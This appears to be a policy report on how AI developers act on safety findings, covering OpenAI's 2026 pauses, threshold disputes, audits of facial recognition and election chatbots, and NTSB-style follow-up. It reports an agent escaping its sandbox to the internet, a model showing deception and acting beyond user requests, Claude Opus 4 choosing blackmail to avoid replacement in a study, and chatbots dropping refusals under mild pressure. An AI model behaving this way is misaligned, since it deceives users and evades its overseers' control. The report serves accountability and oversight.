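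OpenAI reported that the pauses came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would limit the release over hacking concerns. The finding changed how OpenAI trained and released the model, but only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the launch. Releasing the model was consistent with the framework, which requires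 enough safeguards for a Critical model but doesn't forbid its release.

Anthropic has handled the same kind of uncertainty in two ways. It released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 as a precaution, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and then dropped that threshold.

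In the February case, Anthropic changed the rule and kept the product as it was. Its stated reason was that heavy duties tempt a company not to say that a model has crossed a threshold. That is also an argument for keeping the threshold and letting someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed it. Anthropic could answer that an outsider would face the same vague question, since no agreed test shows whether a model can do all of a junior researcher's work. That would be a good reason to write a clearer threshold, but not necessarily to drop the duty attached to the old one.

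Developers will sometimes need to change thresholds, because they set them before they know what future models will be like. They could make such changes less suspicious by judging every model already under test by the old thresholds and applying the new ones only to later models. They could also publish how recent models would have fared under both.

### Two halts in September 2026

OpenAI's next pause began with a training exercise on September 20. An AI agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent reached a public chatbot service after finding a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

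OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It explained that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the agent reached the internet, the first assumption was false and the argument for continuing no longer held.

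Writing down the assumptions made this finding harder to dismiss. If OpenAI had assured itself only that the environment was secure, staff could have argued that one harmless visit to a chatbot didn't change much. There was some evidence for treating the finding as minor, since the reports describe no damage and the gap was specific and engineers could close it.

OpenAI also set stricter conditions for restarting than in July, when it resumed its tests after repairing the holes it knew about. This time it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further red-teaming of the whole system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after 11 days. The public heard about it on October 23, when OpenAI told Reuters and other reporters that it had tightened security and barred internet access. Outsiders therefore had no chance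 to question the evidence before training resumed.

OpenAI's later rules make some halts automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs offline and that a job stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt, the system stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds. In late September, OpenAI also wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

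During the same pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That strength is closely related to one of the model's faults, because a model that seldom asks permission saves its user time but may also do something the user would have forbidden. Early users might well have rated GPT-6.1 Astra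 highly, so their ratings would have been poor evidence against the alignment tests.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as one of the problems that should block a launch, and sixteen months later deception helped to block one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to find out whether the company had fixed the faults or only moved on to another model.

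### Whether ordinary findings count too

The halts of 2026 are evidence that findings can stop work at OpenAI. They took time and money, and a developer that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less expensive response. But most of them followed an extreme event: agents had broken into another company, a model might have reached the highest danger level in the framework, or an agent had escaped onto the internet. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives about weak monitoring, and the executives reportedly answered that the tests had to keep moving.

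GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that less dramatic findings can also affect launch decisions, because OpenAI's own tests found the faults before any customer had the model. But OpenAI might have decided differently at another time, since it confirmed the decision eight days after the September escape, when its most capable models were already on hold and the company was under unusual scrutiny.

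Counting halts is a poor way to compare how companies respond to safety findings. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted in August that it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. It may have been right, but a company with excellent safeguards and a company that ignores its testers could both go a year without a pause.

The number of false alarms would be more informative. In the worked example, a developer that delayed after every flag would hold back 730 of the 4,000 models, 570 of which would be sound. A developer that takes moderate warnings seriously should therefore have a record of many delays that proved unnecessary. Every halt described here followed a fault or a dangerous capability that proved real. OpenAI may be waiting until it is nearly certain of a problem, or it may announce only the delays that prove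 justified.

An outside evaluator would need internal records to tell these explanations apart. The evaluator could draw a random sample of findings from the company's log, including minor ones, and check what happened to each. If findings generally influence the company's decisions, moderately serious ones should often have led to a new test, a repair or a short delay, even when a launch was close and nobody outside knew about them. The records should also show cases in which the Safety Advisory Group recommended more than management wanted to do, and how management responded.

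## Judging the reasons a developer gives for rejecting a finding

A developer that doesn't want to act on a finding usually gives a reason, and the reason may be a good one, because tests of AI systems go wrong in many ways and outsiders often work with little information. The same few reasons come up repeatedly, and each can also be used as an excuse.

### A finding that deserved an objection

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Its accuracy had apparently fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

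Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither could tell primes from other numbers. If half the numbers had been prime, both would have scored 50%. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and the drop in score was much smaller, from 84% to 51%.

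"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" also reported that much less of the code written by GPT-4's June version ran as delivered than the earlier version's. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as part of the program, so working code could fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor named a specific fault that anyone could check, and correcting it changed the result. Part of the finding still held, since GPT-4's behaviour had changed between versions and a fall from 84% to 51% is large. A developer with a similar objection should say how much of the finding still holds once the fault is corrected.

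### The test used the wrong settings

Objecting to a test's settings is a good answer if customers never use those settings and the fault disappears under the ones they do use. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had accepted matches at 80% confidence, whereas police should use 99%.

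A higher threshold reduces false matches, but 80% was the default, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, said in 2019 that it used no threshold at all. To justify its objection, Amazon needed to show both that the errors disappeared at 99% and that police departments used that setting.

A similar dispute arose before the November 2026 US midterm elections. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Part of the evidence came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), which commissioned a test of seven AI products using common questions from Google's autocomplete. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that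 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the research through its API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

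Anthropic's objection is plausible, because it gives Claude default instructions on its consumer website that a developer using the API doesn't automatically get. But Anthropic's phrase "may not have been active" describes only a possibility, and the company didn't identify a safeguard that would have corrected the answers. IFPG's reply directly addresses the objection, but its October summary doesn't include the comparison, so readers have to take its word. For now, IFPG has the stronger case because it says it ran the relevant test.

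A reader could check this by putting the same questions to the website. Proof News did something similar in 2024. Its article *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had reported that experts rated about half of several models' answers inaccurate. For a later article, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, testers asked the free consumer chatbots questions that models had previously got wrong. They asked each chatbot six questions, enough to find a continuing fault but too few to estimate an error rate.

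Microsoft said only that it had improved Copilot's election answers. That may be true, but nobody can judge it without a new test.

### The version was old

Developers replace models often, so they may object that a published test describes a product nobody uses any more. The objection is valid if the new version passes the same test and customers have moved to it. Amazon made this objection in 2019, in a dispute that also produced unusually good evidence about how companies respond to public criticism.

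In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they labeled by skin type and gender. The software made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

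Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
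| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and improved most on the group it had highlighted. Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to what the named companies' rates had been a year earlier.

#### Amazon's objections

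Amazon said that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition. It also said that they had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that no conclusions could be drawn from this about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Amazon reported that in its own tests, a current version made no false matches at 99% confidence, and the accuracy of the software's gender classification did not differ significantly between ethnic groups.

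Buolamwini replied that bias in one of a company's facial products was a reason to check the others. She also asked Amazon to submit its system to public tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2019, more than two dozen AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

Amazon was right that guessing gender and matching identities are different tasks. But the audit's claim was about guessing gender, so a good result on matching identities couldn't refute it. Amazon's own gender test was more relevant, but outsiders couldn't rerun it on the same photographs and software. IBM's experience suggests why outside testing matters. In its own test of its new version, IBM measured an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the second audit found 17%.

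In December 2019, NIST published results for 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate had only small differences. The results justified concern about the industry's facial recognition in general, but Amazon had not taken part, so they didn't show whether Rekognition had the same problem.

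In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, saying it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. The murder of George Floyd had recently set off nationwide protests against police violence, and IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the protests and IBM's announcement.

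#### What the comparison says about public naming

The table shows the pattern we would expect if publicly naming companies made them fix faults. General progress in the field explains the pattern less well, because Amazon had plenty of money and skilled staff but still had a high error rate.

The study can't measure the size of the effect, though. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, so those companies might also have improved. For example, Kairos could have halved its error rate from 45% without being named. The study covered only five companies, and the named ones weren't chosen at random. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other faces.

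Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that audits can lead companies to fix only the tasks and groups that the auditors measured. Microsoft went further in 2022, announcing that it would retire the criticised feature, which guesses people's gender. Publicly naming companies probably helps, at least when a fault is measurable and embarrassing, but may work less well when ordinary customers can't understand the finding.

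### The scenario was unrealistic

An artificial test can prove that a system is capable of a behaviour but usually can't show how often it occurs. NPR's reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters pressed them, for instance by saying they were "in a hurry", every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was meant to elicit a particular response and was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT".

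That would be a good answer to a claim that most voters get such lists, but it doesn't address the finding that a chatbot stops refusing under mild pressure. Being in a hurry is a common situation.

Usage data can help settle how common a scenario is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, which supports the view that such requests are rare. But 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting in general, so the data are much less reassuring about Claude giving wrong registration deadlines.

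Researchers can also test whether an experiment's artificial setup explains its result. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put models in an invented company where the models could blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised that the exercise was fictional.

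### No harm followed

A lack of observed harm is evidence of safety if there have been many opportunities for harm and someone would have noticed it. Suppose a developer has seen no harm in 300 uses of a feature. If 1% of uses caused harm, the developer would still have a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none. At a million uses a month, that rate would mean 10,000 harmful events a month.

A developer relying on this reply should therefore publish the number of uses, how it looked for harm and what prevented that harm. A safeguard that blocked the same attack in repeated tests is a good explanation, but an attacker's loss of interest isn't, because the next attacker may persist. OpenAI's agents broke rules in May and June 2026 without obvious harm, then broke into Hugging Face in July.

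### The rule does not mean that

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own safety framework, which a new California law required it to follow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires such models to have safeguards against behaviour like deception and sabotaging safety research. Midas claimed OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before the release.

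OpenAI replied that Midas had misinterpreted the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It considered the extra safeguards necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

A developer's interpretation is most credible if the developer adopted it before having anything to gain from it. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. That interpretation would be more credible if it also appeared in an older internal document, or if OpenAI had followed it in an earlier decision to its own disadvantage. Readers can test the interpretation by showing the original wording to someone who doesn't know about the dispute and asking what it requires.

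Even if OpenAI was right about the rule, it still had to show that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. According to Fortune (2026), it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it added strong cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution. It was unsure how to measure autonomy, yet it decided that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary. There may be a technical reason for the difference, but OpenAI didn't give one in its reported reply.

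OpenAI's reply is weak on the public evidence, but that evidence does not refute it. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack in July, the founder of Midas argued that an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level on a plain reading of the same framework. OpenAI could prevent some of these disputes by having outsiders check the rules for ambiguity before the next launch.

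### The critic is biased or lacks context

A critic's motives matter less when readers can check the claim. Some of IFPG's questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, so a company might fairly ask how the testers chose their questions. But however they chose them, anyone can look up the registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district and check whether Claude got them wrong.

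Missing context is a better objection if the developer names the missing fact and explains how it changes the conclusion. The developer can often supply that context, as Anthropic did for METR in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

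METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

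A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it in one of its thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses this threshold if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a recent update to its threshold for automated AI research.

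In that report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

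In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The range of estimates is consistent with Anthropic's more cautious view, but it doesn't justify a firmer public statement than the private report supported.

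Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since helping competitors move faster could increase the danger METR was studying. But the redactions mean that outsiders who dispute METR's conclusion lack context through no fault of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

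METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

### A procedure for a fair rejection

A developer can reject a finding fairly by committing in advance to accept the result of a new test. Otherwise, motivated scepticism may lead it to find a new objection to each unwelcome result. The dispute over Claude's voting answers is simple enough to illustrate the procedure.

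1. **State the objection before seeing a rerun.** Anthropic would name the safeguard missing from the API and explain how it should improve the answers. It would list any other objections at the same time.
2. **Say what result would change your mind.** Suppose Anthropic expected an error rate of 10% on its website, compared with the one in three that IFPG found. The two sides could agree on 100 questions and count more than 20 wrong answers as confirming the finding. If the true rate were either 10% or 33%, this rule would give the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time, assuming that errors on different questions are independent.
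3. **Let the critic rerun the test.** IFPG would put the questions to the website, and someone acceptable to both sides would mark the answers against official election rules without knowing which interface produced them. Anthropic could watch but not change the questions or the model during the test. If a finding suggests immediate danger, the developer should pause the activity while the rerun takes place.
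4. **Publish both views.** The two sides would release the questions, answers and marks, along with any remaining disagreement. METR did something similar after finding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, as METR (2026) explains. It published one review of the report as it stood and another, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could therefore see what METR had originally criticised as well as how far the expected changes would answer it.

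## Tracking a remedy until someone else has checked it

A developer that accepts a finding will usually announce eventually that it has fixed the fault. Even an honest announcement can be wrong, for instance because the developer tested the fix too narrowly or because a later version of the model brought the fault back. Verified closure means that someone who did not make the fix has confirmed that the fault is gone.

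Other fields have procedures for following up on a recommendation after the recipient has promised to act. Some require only a reply, while others have an outsider judge what the recipient did.

### The NTSB's procedure

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress separated it from the department in 1974, because the department regulates transport and an accident may expose its own failings.

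The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) numbers each safety recommendation and addresses it to a named recipient. In September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control mechanism unscrew in flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, responded to recommendation A-23-6 by changing its maintenance manual to instruct mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. Most recommendations take several years to close, and the board closed this one and two related ones in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

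When the board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires a written reply within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for anything it adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board must publish both documents in a free public database.

In July, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an order that shortens the deadline for urgent recommendations to 30 days. It also tells the department's agencies to meet the board at least quarterly and to report serious disagreements, including those over cost, so that the department's leaders know about them. Requiring such reports makes it harder for a dispute to end quietly at a lower level, as one did the night before the Challenger launch.

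The 90-day duty applies to the Secretary, not to manufacturers or airlines. The board's staff may have to keep asking other recipients for a reply. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports 138 emails and phone calls in one year to recipients who had not replied.

The board then grades each response publicly. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen grades, of which these are the most useful for comparison with AI:

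| Grade | When the board gives it |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient reports that it has finished, and its action complies |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the board thinks further argument is pointless |
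| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient refuses, and its reasons persuade the board |

The last grade allows for mistaken recommendations. A recipient might show, for example, that the proposed change would create other problems. The board decides whether the objection is good enough, so a recipient can't close a recommendation just by rejecting it.

The procedure is weaker on testing, because the board bases its grade on what the recipient reports and on any supporting documents. In the seaplane case, it could read the new manual, but a manual doesn't prove that mechanics follow it. The board's closure is an independent judgement that the recipient took a suitable step. AI developers could often go further, because an outsider can repeat an attack on a model much more easily than watch every mechanic who services a seaplane.

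### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone to follow them, but the figure excludes open recommendations, of which there were 1,143 in September 2025.

In 2025, the board closed 43 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them (84%) as acceptable. At the end of the year, another 197 were still open with responses the board considered unacceptable. A recipient can therefore keep a recommendation out of the closed total for years by continuing to argue.

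In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues looked at the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation recommendations since 2000. Nearly a quarter of those sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had either been closed with the FAA's response judged unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. In 2016, the board recommended that the FAA require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter flights and similar services. That recommendation is still open, and the board has repeated it five times. At least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant, died in the later accidents that prompted the repeats, although recorders would not necessarily have saved them.

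The FAA told the reporters that it agrees with the vast majority of the board's recommendations. Randy Babbitt, who once ran the agency, pointed out that it must weigh the costs and benefits of a major new rule, whereas the board can recommend whatever it likes. That difference is legitimate, since a regulator can accept that a danger is real and still conclude that a particular remedy costs too much. Because the two agencies exchange letters publicly, others can at least see that this was the reason and check the calculation.

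### Why recommendations count without enforcement

The NTSB attributes its influence to its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. The agency is hardly a neutral judge of that, but its independence probably helps, since it neither runs the transport system nor earns money from it. Publication also makes refusal riskier, because if a similar accident happens later, anyone can look up who received the warning, when, and how they answered.

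Others can then use the board's record to pressure the recipient. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations about the airspace in March, and it says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

Other changes have been much slower. For about two decades, the board had been recommending ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the FAA had still not acted on that recommendation after the collision. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said the equipment would have prevented the accident if both aircraft had carried it.

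The board finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained that many serious gaps were no closer to being addressed and urged Congress to pass a bill. Victims' families travelled repeatedly to the Capitol to lobby for one. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the House and Senate passed competing bills and that leading lawmakers announced a compromise in December, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

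The board's recommendations gave Congress a detailed list to work from, and because the board had kept repeating them, nobody could call the collision unforeseeable. But two decades of recommendations about ADS-B In had not been enough to prompt action without a disaster. An AI evaluator that publishes an unfixed fault should expect a similar result if no regulator, customer or legislator is willing to act on it.

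### A check before the next launch

NASA arranged a more direct check after the space shuttle Columbia broke up because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. The accident investigators listed 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before the shuttle flew again. In 2003, the agency set up an advisory panel led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey to judge whether it had carried them out.

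For each recommendation, the Return to Flight Task Group's *Assessment of the CAIB Recommendations* quotes the original wording, explains how the panel interpreted it, describes NASA's work and gives a verdict. Readers can compare the verdict with what the investigators asked for, so it is hard to weaken a recommendation unnoticed.

The panel concluded that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. On the other three, Astronomy reported, NASA had not eliminated all the debris that could damage the shuttle, hardened the heat shield enough against impacts, or developed a way to repair it in orbit. These three dealt most directly with what had destroyed Columbia, so a count of 12 out of 15 made NASA's position look better than it was.

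NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had the final say, according to *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations*. Discovery launched on July 26, 2005. A large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle, and the crew landed safely two weeks later. NASA then grounded the fleet again and did not fly another shuttle until July 2006.

*Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* quotes the Return to Flight Task Group's final report as saying that the tank would "always shed debris", perhaps including pieces large enough to do critical damage. The group also wrote that the unmet recommendations "should not imply that the Space Shuttle is unsafe". It had good reason to be careful, since its job was to compare NASA's work with the recommendations, not to decide whether to fly. But the group still offered reassurance about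 the shuttle's safety, which it was leaving NASA to judge.

The check was useful even though NASA went ahead with the launch. NASA knew which recommendations it had not met, and an outside panel had said so publicly, so NASA couldn't claim to have finished the work and had to accept the remaining risk openly. The foam loss then confirmed that the panel had been right to leave that item open. An AI developer could divide responsibility the same way, with an outsider judging whether each fix is complete and the company deciding whether to launch and answering for that decision.

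### When recipients only have to reply

In England and Wales, a coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of further deaths must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk. The recipient must reply within 56 days, either describing what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explaining why it will do nothing. Unlike the American rule, this one applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and its deadline is shorter. But the law sets no penalty for failing to reply, and nobody has the job of grading the replies or checking that recipients keep their promises.

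France, Aronson and colleagues (2023) studied 704 of these reports in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*. The coroners should have received 1,245 replies, but 630 of them (51%) did not appear on the official website. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never published, so the true share of missing replies is probably lower. A later study of reports on maternal deaths also found published replies to fewer than half. The Chief Coroner has since begun publishing the names of recipients that miss the deadline.

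That should produce more replies, though not necessarily better ones. A hospital could meet its duty by promising new training that it never provides. The NTSB would leave such a recommendation open until the hospital reported that it had provided the training.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. It can reject the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

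The board tracks what happens to its recommendations and publishes the results. It counts a recommendation as implemented only if published information demonstrates it. If Meta says it has acted but publishes no evidence, the board puts the recommendation in a separate category. This simple rule keeps a company's claims from counting as results, and an AI evaluator could adopt it without any new legal power. But the board still depends heavily on what Meta chooses to publish, and published evidence that a feature exists doesn't prove that it works well.

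### Unchecked fixes at AI developers

According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

Outside testers often can't check a developer's fixes because their access ends with the test. Their contract could include a retest once the developer says the fixes are finished. The original testers already know how to reproduce the fault, so the retest should take much less time than the first test. But they may tend to repeat what they tried before, which is a reason to have a second tester try new variants.

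Researchers with no contract have even less control over what happens to their findings. Independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed them, according to an AI-generated summary printed with The New York Times story about the company's ignored warnings. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues. The summary is weak evidence for a general pattern, but it fits the case of Patrick Wardle, whose team's report made progress only after Wardle personally contacted people at the company. A public record of when each report arrived and when OpenAI answered would let outsiders check whether the company acts promptly.

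#### A common system for reporting flaws

Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes a three-part proposal for extending them to general-purpose AI, meaning models that people use for many different tasks.

Researchers would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would pass reports on to everyone affected, because the same attack often works on several companies' models and a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

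Developers could reasonably worry about the number of reports, because someone has to find out whether a report like "The chatbot gave a bad answer" describes a serious flaw or a single unlucky response. A standard form helps by requiring enough detail for a rerun. Sharing reports widely also makes an attack more likely to leak before anyone has blocked it, so the centre would need to control who sees the details.

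Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay outsiders for some kinds of security reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards for ways around their safeguards against biological weapons. But these programmes tend to be narrower than Longpre and colleagues proposed. When Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards, and asked people to report them through the feedback tools in its products. The shared centre appears to have made the least progress.

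Even full adoption would mainly help reports reach someone who can act on them. A researcher could fill in the form correctly, be thanked promptly and paid, and never learn whether the fix worked.

### A ledger of findings

A developer could track its fixes in a ledger with one row per finding. Each row would give the finding's number, the model version, the person responsible, the deadline, the developer's response and the result of any independent retest. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators regularly list outstanding recommendations, and these lists would provide much of this information.

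Suppose a developer has 20 findings in its ledger and declares 12 of them fixed. An outside tester retests eight of those 12, and six of the fixes hold.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not declared fixed | 8 |
| Declared fixed, not retested | 4 |
| Declared fixed, failed the retest | 2 |
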